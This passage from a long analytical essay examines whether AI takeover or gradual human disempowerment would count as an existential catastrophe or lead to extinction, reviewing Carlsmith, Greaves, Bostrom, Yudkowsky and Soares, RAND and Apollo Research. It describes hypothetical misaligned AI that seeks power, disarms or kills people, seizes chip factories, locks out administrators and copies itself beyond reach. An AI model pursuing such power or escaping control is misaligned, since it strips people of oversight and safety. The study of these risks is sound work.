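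Tarsney reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and shows that an agent that picks whatever best serves its goals would never prefer another position to it. An agent with a good chance of getting close to absolute power would therefore be tempted to try, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt had severe downsides. The general usefulness of power is a much weaker guide to what AI systems will do in a world of many competing powers, where none can hope to get close to absolute power.

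### Without a takeover

Bales sets gradual disempowerment aside. He mentions that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand or steer, and says in his notes that many systems with narrow goals might together do what a single ambitious one would. In the country with 1,000 units of electricity, 71 modest systems using 10 units each would leave people with 290, less than they need, even if no system aimed to get more than its share or to take anything from anyone.

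The gradual argument therefore avoids most of Bales's conditions, since it doesn't depend on AI having wide-scope goals or a reason to prefer force to trade. But it still needs a reason why AI's power-to would reduce people's, because a machine that does your job better than you do doesn't remove your ability to do it. Kulveit and colleagues supply this step by claiming that institutions serve people because they depend on people.

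In Bales's first argument, people are at risk while they are useful, because AI has a reason to control their labour, whereas for Kulveit and colleagues, people are safe while they are useful and at risk afterwards. Which is right depends largely on whether AI would gain more from forcing people to work or from trading with them. Slaves were useful to their owners, but this did not protect them from domination. Workers who could sell their labour to someone else, or go on strike, could use their usefulness to gain influence.

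In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson questions the other half of the argument. He thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Someone who hires a good architect gets a house closer to what they wanted than someone who draws the plans themselves. But the client can dismiss the architect, so the comparison holds only if people could take decisions back from AI.

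Influence over what people believe fits none of the three forms well. Suppose a chatbot gradually changes what millions of voters want, and their governments then carry out those new wishes. The voters are comfortable, nobody forces them to do anything, and their votes still count. Bales says this isn't disenfranchisement but raises similar problems. *Who's in Charge?* uses the term "situational disempowerment" for a related effect in individual conversations, where someone comes to hold distorted beliefs or acts against their own values. It points out that this can happen without the person losing any abilities, so a measure of what people are able to do could miss it.

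## Whether lasting disempowerment is an existential catastrophe if people survive

Suppose humanity is permanently disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, but the AI systems in charge treat people well. Everyone has a good home, excellent doctors, friends and plenty of time for painting or football, and this lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable. People have lost only their say in the course of civilisation. If step 5 holds for every kind of lasting disempowerment, this world is an existential catastrophe.

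Whether lasting disempowerment is an existential catastrophe if people survive depends partly on how the term is defined. Greaves compares four definitions, and the answer differs among them.

### Four definitions

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Greaves revises this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The revision specifies premature extinction because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and it refers to intelligent, sentient life because it shouldn't matter whether our descendants still belong to the species *Homo sapiens*. The comfortable world is not a catastrophe by this definition, but neither is a permanent, worldwide dictatorship, so Greaves considers the definition too narrow.

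The other three definitions ask how much humanity has lost, measured as value, expected value or potential. Some invented figures show how they differ. Suppose that with people in charge there is an even chance of a splendid future, worth 100, and of humanity dying out almost at once, worth 0. The comfortable world is worth 30 for certain. Greaves leaves the size of the loss vague, and suggests that the threshold might be 90% of the future's value, though 50% would also be reasonable. With a threshold of 50%, the results are:

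| Definition | With people in charge | In the comfortable world | Is it a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People may survive | People survive | No |
| Loss of value | 100 or 0, depending on what people would have done | 30 | Only if people would have built the splendid future |
| Loss of expected value | 50 on average | 30 | No, since the loss is 40% |
| Loss of potential, meaning the best future still possible | 100 | 30 | Yes, since the loss is 70% |

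With a threshold of 90%, the comfortable world would not be a catastrophe under any of the definitions. If that world were worth only 10, the loss would be 80%, so it would count as a catastrophe under the expected-value definition with the lower threshold.

Nobody can apply the definition by value until the future is over. It also gives odd results. If helping a stranger across the road somehow leads to a permanent tyranny a century later, then under this definition the help was an existential catastrophe.

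The definition by potential gives the wrong answer when there is a small chance of escape. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Because the best future is still possible, humanity has lost no potential, yet the dictatorship surely ought to count as an existential catastrophe. Similarly, the comfortable world would stop being a catastrophe if there were the slightest chance that the AI systems would hand back control and people would then build the splendid future. Greaves concludes that potential has to take account of how likely each future is, which makes it equivalent to expected value.

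Expected value also poses a difficulty because it depends on what people know. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Suppose everyone else thinks there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 10 if it is and 100 if it isn't. For them, the expected value of the future is 91. When they learn the truth, it falls to 10, so the discovery might seem to be the catastrophe. Greaves prefers to consider what an event would cause rather than what it is evidence of. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the catastrophe happened when the regime took over.

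Gradual disempowerment may have no single moment when humanity loses a large fraction of its future. Replacing one more clerk with AI never causes such a loss. Greaves also considers a definition that compares the future's expected value at two dates, using the objective chances at each. Under this definition, a gradual loss over fifty years could count as a catastrophe even if no single step did. She finds this version more complicated because the chances depend on whether one describes the world in terms of, say, biology or politics.

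### A century or for ever

For Bostrom, damage to humanity's potential must be permanent as well as drastic to count as an existential catastrophe. He lists three classes of existential risk besides extinction, and the comfortable world might belong to any of them.

Lasting disempowerment would count as permanent stagnation if the AI systems stopped technology from advancing. Humanity would then never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. A civilisation can also stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, or by collapsing again each time it recovers.

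If the AI systems kept inventing, the comfortable world might instead be what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly put this right. Civilisation may never put its technology to good use, or it may start well but be bound to decay, for example because rival AI systems compete until they use up the resources people live on. In the last class, subsequent ruination, civilisation starts well with no such built-in flaw, but something later ruins it, such as an attack by hostile aliens.

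None of the classes in Bostrom's scheme is defined by who is in charge, so people's powerlessness matters only through its effect on what civilisation achieves. Because he counts all intelligent life from Earth as humanity, what the AI systems achieve may count too.

If people lost their influence in 2100 and won it back in 2200, billions would live and die without any say in how the world was run. But Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, calls a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples their prospects irreversibly, as opposed to one that people can recover from or cope with. A terminal outcome might be life in prison for one person, or permanent enslavement for a whole people. A century of powerlessness is closer to the recoverable kind, because people eventually regain their influence.

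In the 2013 paper, Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" because a good future could last for billions. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a century is one ten-millionth of that. The Atlantic slave trade was also brief by this measure, so an event can be an atrocity and still fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic case to test whether an existential catastrophe must be permanent. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in torment, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The suffering could be as great a loss as extinction, so a definition based on expected value would count it as an existential catastrophe. A definition that requires permanence would exclude it. Greaves thinks we might want to exclude it to concentrate on real dangers, which would damage the whole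 future.

So a temporary loss can in principle be as bad as a permanent one, but a century without influence would have to be extraordinarily bad to qualify. A temporary loss could also do permanent harm if people got their votes back but not everything else. By 2200, for example, the AI systems might have claimed every nearby star, or raised three generations of children to believe that people shouldn't govern themselves.

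### A good future under AI

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He is more confident in it than in any of the other five, although he says he hasn't thought about it very much. The premise is narrower than step 5 because it concerns only unintended disempowerment.

The main reason to doubt that lasting disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is that the AI systems in control might create a good future. Some people expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to end up with similar goals, because those goals are the right ones. Carlsmith disagrees. He says that if you program an AI system to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it won't begin to see that it should win, or reduce poverty, even once it understands what people mean by "good". Intelligent agents might also treat others well in the hope of being treated well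 in return, but AI systems with far more power than people would have little to gain from this. He adds that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities. He mentions, but doesn't examine, the chance that the systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some human goals.

Carlsmith thinks some AI systems may eventually have just claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them may be right. But he wants people to make that decision deliberately, understanding what is at stake, instead of having it forced on them.

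That is a good reason to avoid losing power by accident, but it doesn't show that the result would be bad. Two people who meet because one boarded the wrong train may have a happy marriage. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe therefore depends on the systems having goals that would leave little of value. It is much weaker in the comfortable world, where the systems already care enough about people to look after them.

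Some writers would welcome a future without humans. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich argues that developing intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction would be "the best thing that could happen to humans" and to the rest of life on Earth. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues for a similar conclusion. He claims that if people can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He adds that people may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. He concludes that people should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to creatures with better lives.

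On this reasoning, the fault in the comfortable world is that its people would be using land and energy that could support happier minds.

The philosopher John Danaher argues more mildly that creating artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because people care that lives like theirs will continue after they die. This reason for wanting successors is not a reason to want humans gone.

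Shiller's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people can choose the creatures' traits, which they would no longer be doing if they had lost control of AI. His argument supports a planned replacement by carefully designed beings, but it gives very little reason to be relaxed about a takeover by systems whose goals went wrong.

Bostrom says intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient. He describes machines that replace humanity and build a rich, capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so there may be nobody to enjoy the wealth. Greaves adds in a note that replacement by unconscious machines need not be a catastrophe if the machines go on to create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind.

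A defender of AI successors can reply that human intelligence doesn't guarantee good values either, as the treatment of farm animals suggests. The fair comparison is between the future people would probably make and the one AI would probably make. But most people care at least about their own children and friends, and a misaligned system might care about nobody. Anyone who expects it to do better than people needs evidence about its goals, because intelligence alone doesn't show that those goals are good.

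### Losing what makes us human

Step 5 might also be true if the people in the comfortable world were no longer humanity in the sense that matters. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, shows that many philosophers who worry about extinction mean more by the word than a species. She gives three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population.
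- A virus removes everybody's ability to reason.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and thinks it has ended in all three. If the definition left out bodies, conscious machines could count as humanity, and she doesn't think they should. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, she says it may make no difference to the universe whether humans or robots do science and make art, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She thinks intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans simply dying out. Shiller would presumably reply that a preference for one's own kind is a poor reason to deny better lives to others.

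Finneron-Burns's definition does not include power. People who can't decide whether to settle other planets can still reason, paint and live well, and hardly anyone alive today has much influence over such things. By her definition, humanity would survive in the comfortable world unless powerlessness led to some further loss. She mentions a version of the virus case in which people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. Whether comfort under AI would have the same effect is an empirical question.

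Her claim that humanity has ended in the wretched world, where every life is miserable, is harder to accept. It implies that a successful revolt 200 years later would bring humanity back from extinction. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived something terrible. Finneron-Burns discusses a view that allows this, on which flourishing makes humanity valuable but is not part of what humanity is.

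The word "extinction" is just as ambiguous. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three senses of it. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever. Final extinction happens if it disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if it has successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If an AI system killed everyone to make paperclips, this would be terminal but not final extinction, because the system would be humanity's successor. It would also be normative extinction, since a future of nothing but paperclips has no value.

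Torres warns that some people who campaign against extinction care only about the last two senses. Torres mainly means transhumanists, who want technology to turn people into something better, and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Some of the evidence is striking. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, cheerfully concluded that the human race was in its last century and suggested how to hasten its end. But Torres also relies on Ord's remark that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander its potential. A person could agree with Ord and still be horrified at the thought of *Homo sapiens* disappearing.

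None of Torres's three kinds of extinction has happened in the comfortable world. But if you may decide which qualities humanity must have in order to survive, you can easily construct an argument that it is extinct:

- Governing themselves is part of what makes humans human.
- AI takes this away from them for ever.
- Humanity is extinct once it has lost what makes it human.
- So AI makes humanity extinct.

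The argument is valid, and anyone who accepts step 4 has already granted most of the second premise. The third premise is a decision about how to use the word "extinction". With that definition, the conclusion follows almost at once, but it adds little to step 4. It doesn't mean that anybody dies, or that the future has lost most of its value. Similarly, a regular customer might say that a restaurant died when the old chef left, which may be a fair judgement of the cooking even though the restaurant is still open.

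The change also affects what counts as evidence. People living happily in 2101 would disprove a prediction that AI will have killed everyone by 2100, but not a prediction that AI will have made humanity "extinct" in the new sense. The two predictions also call for different precautions, since a sealed shelter full of food might save people from a massacre but would not preserve self-government. Eisikovits, who also uses "existential" for losses that people live through, avoids the confusion by saying that the species will survive them.

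### The part that evidence cannot settle

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) asks what is bad about extinction. Some people think it is only the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, while others think it is also, or mainly, that all the people who might have lived later never will. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends the human future. Most people see the difference between peace and the first war as the greater one.

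This disagreement also affects how people judge a world in which humans live comfortably but have permanently lost control. For people who object only to suffering and early death, that world may be sad or humiliating, but it is far less bad than extinction. For people who agree with Parfit, how bad it is depends on how many good lives will never be lived.

Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, there would be 10 million billion (10^16) lives. If civilisation spread through space and most minds ran on computers, there could be at least 10^52. Measured against the second number, a humanity that stays on Earth loses practically everything, even if it governs itself and freely votes never to leave. AI systems that filled the galaxy with happy minds could make up the loss, even if humans decided nothing. This defence of step 5 therefore depends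 on the number of good lives and has little to do with who holds power.

If lasting disempowerment is an existential catastrophe because of the lost power itself, then governing ourselves must matter for its own sake. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that several theorists now base part of the case against extinction on the value of humanity's existence itself. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society. If AI took over that project, people might live comfortably and follow its successes as spectators. Someone who shares Adams's view could regard this as a tragedy even if nobody was unhappy.

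Research on AI may show what goals AI systems have, whether people who depend on them lose the ability to reason, and how hard it would be to take power back. It may even show whether the systems are conscious, though nobody yet knows how to test for this reliably. But it can't settle how much self-government is worth compared with comfort, whether it matters that our successors are human, or whether it is a loss if people who could have existed never do. Two people living in the comfortable world could therefore agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

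## From disempowerment to extinction

Step 6, the claim that humans die out, differs from step 5 because facts alone could settle it. It is false in the comfortable world for as long as the Earth stays habitable, because people go on living. Anyone who expects a loss of control to end in extinction has to explain what would kill people and why it would kill all of them.

There are four main candidates:

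- AI systems kill people on purpose, because people could still shut them down or build a rival.
- AI systems take the land, energy and materials that people live on.
- AI systems ruin the conditions for human life as a side effect of something else, or stop running the services that keep people alive.
- People kill each other, or starve, in wars and breakdowns that follow the loss of control.

War and breakdown are the easiest of these to imagine, but they would probably leave survivors. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Other modellers expect less soot and a milder outcome, and even 5 billion deaths would leave roughly 3 billion people alive. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?* points out that animals with large ranges survive disasters better, and that humans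 have the largest range of any mammal. If a disaster killed 99% of a population of 7.8 billion, 78 million people would remain, which is more than the population of France.

A society that had collapsed would be worse at surviving the next disaster. Cities can't feed themselves for long without power and transport, and a world recovering from a nuclear war might fail to deflect an asteroid it could otherwise have stopped. Catastrophes in quick succession are therefore more dangerous than the same catastrophes spread over centuries. But extinction would still require something that killed the herders and islanders who had depended least on the cities.

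Humanity could also die out without anybody dying early. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the last. With 30 years to a generation, a population of 8 billion would fall below 4,000 in 630 years. This might happen to a comfortable, powerless humanity if most people came to prefer AI companions to families. But communities that kept having many children would make up a growing share of the population, so the decline would probably reverse unless something lowered their birth rates too.

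### The case that everyone dies

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They say these methods give AI systems goals nobody chose, and that very few such goals are best achieved in a world full of living people. In their view, a superintelligent system would have its own uses for the matter and energy people depend on, it would not need their labour, and what they build next could threaten it.

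An earlier post by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers whether such a system might keep people under guard instead. The guards would have to catch every attempt to build a competing superintelligence while people did their best to evade them. Soares thinks taking people apart for materials sounds much easier, and it would avoid leaving "clever antagonists at your rear".

Controlling chip production would take less effort than either option. Nobody can build a superintelligence without advanced chips, and only a few factories can make them. A system strong enough to kill 8 billion people could seize those factories and watch for anybody building another, which would be hard to hide because it takes years and a lot of specialised equipment. The people who are hardest to kill, in remote valleys and on small islands, are also the least able to build a rival. Fear of a rival is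 therefore a strong reason to disarm people, and perhaps to kill many who resist, but a weak reason to hunt down the last few thousand.

Damage to the planet, however, would reach the remote valleys too, and the AI systems in charge could cause it without any wish to kill people. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose a machine economy ran on nuclear fusion and used 10% more energy every year. After about 90 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. On a simple calculation, doubling the heat the planet has to lose would raise its absolute temperature by about 19%, taking the average surface temperature from 15°C to nearly 70°C.

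Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is most convincing when the cause of death is an environmental change such as warming, because AI systems could bring it about just by being indifferent to people and expanding their industry. But that industry would have to keep growing on Earth for most of a century, and the systems would have to prefer this to moving it into space. People would also have to lose the power to object early on, while the warming was still mild.

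Gradual disempowerment might do similar harm through prices. Suppose people's incomes stay the same and food takes a tenth of them. Companies run by AI then bid up the price of land and energy, so that food costs 3% more each year. After 78 years, food would take people's whole income. Voters would demand protected farmland or free food long before that, so famine would follow only if their votes no longer had much effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes lose their effect when a state no longer needs its people.

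### Reasons to leave people alive

Some writers who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously still expect survivors. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts that if misaligned AI systems took over, a large fraction of people would die but literal extinction would be unlikely. A reply to Soares's post accepts that a takeover could easily kill billions, but doubts that this is close to certain.

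One reason to expect survivors is that sparing people might take very few resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the Earth its sunlight and still have practically all the rest. Even a slight concern for people might then be enough for it to spare them.

Yudkowsky has answered this with a comparison. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet you can't get $77 from a billionaire just by pointing out that he wouldn't miss it. Yudkowsky is right that people don't give money away just because they can easily spare it. But the billionaire has no particular interest in you, while the argument for survival rests on the assumption that the AI system has some slight interest in people. Many rich people give far more than $77 to things they care about only mildly.

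The disagreement is largely about whether a misaligned system would care about people at all. AI systems learn from human writing, much of which treats human life as valuable, and some of that concern might survive in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong. The system might instead acquire a distorted version of that concern. For instance, a system that valued human conversation might decide that it could produce better conversations without any humans.

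Sparing the Earth might also require a system to give up much more at the start. A system that already had the rest of the solar system would lose little by sparing the Earth, but its first mines, factories and power stations would all be on the Earth, and leaving people enough land and clean air would slow their expansion. A system with only slight concern for people might not accept the delay.

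Trade and deterrence could protect people during that early period, but only while people could still do useful work for AI systems or threaten them. There could be a dangerous interval after people could no longer do either and before AI systems had so many resources that sparing people would take only a tiny share.

Even if slight concern for humans prevented extinction, it might not keep many people alive. An AI system might put 5,000 people in a well-run reserve and use the rest of the planet for its own purposes. Step 6 would then be false, even though almost everyone had died.

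That is partly why Redwood Research thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't much affect what people do. There is ample reason to prevent a takeover whether it would be expected to kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths of it. This is sensible advice about takeovers, but it doesn't help establish step 6, because good evidence that AI will take over isn't enough to show that humans will die out.

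### How hard it is to kill everyone

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction, a project Vermeer describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). They asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a scenario that would refute it.

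Researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everybody, the fallout could not cover all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team could not rule out extinction from the other two, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Extinction would therefore depend on the disease reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, if only near the poles, but the team thought that somebody might deliberately heat the planet far beyond that.

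According to Vermeer, an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep operating without people after society collapsed. He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but isn't absurd to consider, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

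If he is right about accidents, a malfunction or a badly run war is unlikely to cause human extinction. But his conclusion applies to the scenarios his team studied, in which people start out in control of the planet and can flee, hide and fight back. It is less persuasive for a world that AI already runs. In the scenario where a machine economy overheats the Earth, for example, extinction is not an objective, but people have no way to switch the economy off.

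The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argues that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system should limit itself to three methods. It also argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once an AI system had similar control of humanity, the group says, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that were its goal.

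This is a good reason to think that taking control is much easier than killing everybody. But the condition at the end, "if it wanted to", is most of what step 6 has to establish. After the Dutch defeat, who survived the occupation depended on what the occupiers wanted. Most of the Dutch survived, because Germany wanted their country's labour and produce. About three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews did not survive, because the occupiers wanted them dead and the people who might have protected them had lost the power to do so.

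Extinction wouldn't be inevitable even if AI systems had unlimited time. They would have longer to decide that people were in the way, but they might also move elsewhere, come into conflict with each other or lose control as humans had.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a complete argument would have to show that something dangerous has serious effects in the real world, that those effects spread, that attempts to stop them fail, and that people's efforts to survive and adapt fail too. For example, a collapse of the world's banks would show that a failure can spread, but not that people in fishing villages would starve.

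The paper doesn't estimate the chance of extinction, but it shows how to structure an estimate. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is the chance that the danger arises multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover. One thinks there is a 90% chance that some humans would survive a takeover, which makes the chance of extinction by this route 1%. The other thinks the chance of survivors is only 10%, which makes it 9%. Because they disagree about survival, more research on whether AI will take over might not bring them any closer to agreement about extinction.

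### How few routes researchers have described

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works for accounts of how control might be lost. The same team devised the scale that runs from small deviations to permanent disaster. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of losing control. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate the harm, and four of those ended in human extinction.

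They used the estimates to divide the scale into three degrees:

| Degree | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Less than about $1.4 billion of damage, and easy to contain | An AI agent buys something after its user asked it only to find the cheapest option |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and expensive to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of important computer systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline |
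| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible | Everyone dies |

The other eight scenarios were all bounded. Stix and colleagues suggest they found so few that ended in extinction because writers find it hard to tell a clear story with so many unknowns, and because "there may simply not be many ways" to reach such an outcome.

A count of published scenarios is poor evidence for the second reason, which would be reassuring if it were right. The count covers what researchers have written down, and some may have left out details because publishing them would be dangerous. The filter could also distort the count in the other direction. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, the cost of extinction is unusually easy to calculate, so extinction scenarios were more likely to pass.

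The method also deals poorly with a world where people lose power permanently but live comfortably. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they lacked the information and used the same cost estimate for both, so a permanent loss of power with little economic damage would be rated mild and short. They left human disempowerment out of their review because they considered it too uncertain. Their scale is useful for separating an unauthorized purchase from a disaster, but it can't show how often disempowerment would lead to extinction.

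People can live with some things they can't take back, such as computer viruses. Conficker, a program that spread itself to millions of computers from 2008, was still turning up on machines more than ten years later. Nobody can be sure of removing every copy, yet the internet still works. An AI system that copied itself beyond anyone's reach might likewise become a permanent expense for companies, which would have to keep guarding against it.

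The comparison shows that a loss of control can be irrecoverable without being catastrophic, but not that a runaway AI system would be harmless. Conficker could not invent a new plan when people found a defence against the old one. It also needed working computers to spread to, so it would have gained nothing by destroying the internet. An AI system that depended on power stations run by people would have a similar reason for restraint, but only until it could run the stations itself.

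The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not make this comparison in its discussion of losing control. It says that some experts think outcomes as severe as humanity's marginalisation or extinction are plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. How much harm a system could do also depends on where people deploy it. A system that manages cloud computing has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does. The report lists, as one of the main gaps in the evidence, the lack of detailed accounts of how the danger would unfold, which fits what Stix and colleagues found.

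### Gorillas, cattle and conquered peoples

Nobody has observed humans living under the control of AI, so some researchers look for comparable cases. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects groups of past events that might serve as a starting point for forecasts, but accepts that AI more capable than humans would be unprecedented in an important sense. The relevant cases for step 6 are those that show what happened after control was lost, and there are many among the animals and peoples that have come under human power.

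Both species of gorilla are critically endangered. People have hunted them and cleared their forests for farms, mines and timber, mostly without wanting to wipe them out. This supports the claim that a species can come close to extinction because a stronger one wants something else. But gorillas live in a few African forests, so local damage can threaten a whole gorilla species but not the human species.

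The recovery of the mountain gorilla also gives some support to the case for human survival. In the early 1980s only about 250 were left in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Rangers and vets have protected them since then, partly with money from tourists, and the whole subspecies now numbers more than 1,000. A little concern from a small fraction of humanity was enough to reverse the decline. But this concern came late, and the gorillas could do nothing to bring it about.

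Cattle have done far better in numbers. People keep about 1.5 billion of them for meat and milk, and kill roughly 300 million a year. If Harari is right that humans are "the cows of the future", humans are in little danger of extinction. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, did not have the protection of being kept for food. Its range shrank as farms spread and people hunted it, and the last known one died in Poland in 1627.

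Cattle show that a species can survive by being useful without having a good life. But usefulness protects a species only while it lasts. The United States had more than 20 million horses in the 1910s and only about 3 million horses and mules by 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work. Horses survived because some people still liked riding them or betting on races. If AI did all human work better than humans, people would be in the same position as the horses, and their numbers might depend on whether AI systems had any other reason to keep them.

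Conquered peoples are a closer comparison in some ways, because they could plan, negotiate and rebel. Their fates varied widely. There were perhaps 100,000 Māori in New Zealand when James Cook arrived in 1769, and about 42,000 in 1896, after decades of disease, war and loss of land. Nearly 900,000 people identified as Māori in the 2023 census. Māori have recovered some land and considerable political influence, though they do not govern the country as their ancestors did.

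European settlers, most of whom had come to Newfoundland for the fish, took over the coasts where the Beothuk had fished and hunted seals, and drove them into the interior, where there was less to eat. Hunger, tuberculosis and attacks by settlers killed them, and Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829. Across the Americas, epidemics after the Europeans' arrival killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, largely before anyone understood how the diseases spread.

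These histories support the claim that losing control can lead to mass death, even when those who gain control have other aims. They also show that a people can survive a terrible collapse and regain some of its power. We can't infer from them how likely either outcome would be under AI, partly because the Māori could learn their rulers' language, use their courts and appeal to their consciences. People might do something similar with AI systems that had learned from human writing, but only if the systems cared about what they understood.

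The physical differences are more worrying. Every conqueror in these cases needed the same air and much the same food as the conquered, so none could have stayed on land they had made uninhabitable. An AI system that ran on electricity would not need breathable air or fertile soil.

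## How likely each step is judged to be

Humans have not yet lost control of the world to AI, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how likely that is or how likely people would be to survive it. Estimates therefore depend on judgement, and published ones range from zero to 95%. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but some of it comes from people answering different questions.

### Multiplying the steps

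Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain today and, if it rains today, a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. The chance of rain on both days is 60% of 30%, or 18%. The 60% is a conditional probability, which means it applies only if the first event happens. Without knowing today's weather, you might put tomorrow's chance of rain at 35%. Multiplying 30% by that figure would give 10.5%, which is too low because rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely.

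Carlsmith estimates the risk from power-seeking AI in the same way. The calculation can be pictured as starting with 1,000 imaginary futures and removing, at each premise, those in which it is false. The last column shows what the final estimate would be if that premise were certain and the probabilities of the others stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Futures left | Final answer if certain |
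|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 650 | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 208 | 12.8% |
| Some seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 135 | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 54 | 12.8% |
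| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 | 5.4% |

So about 51 futures in 1,000, or roughly 5%, end in an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. Carlsmith published that estimate in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, though the report still shows the original figures for the premises.

Halving any of the six probabilities would halve the final estimate. The two at 40% have the most room to rise, and raising either to 100% would more than double the estimate. Carlsmith is hesitant about the first, on alignment, partly because he expects tests to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. On the second, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing power.

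The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021. Treating both as certain and keeping his other four figures gives 9.9%. The last premise could matter a great deal to a reader who disagrees with him about values. If that reader kept his other five original figures but saw only a 20% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, perhaps because they expected people to live comfortably, the result would be about 1%.

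Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. When he tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Why the product is a lower bound

The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument, mentioned earlier for its premise about misaligned goals, has five steps:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
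2. If so, somebody will build such AI by then.
3. If somebody does, some of that AI will be misaligned.
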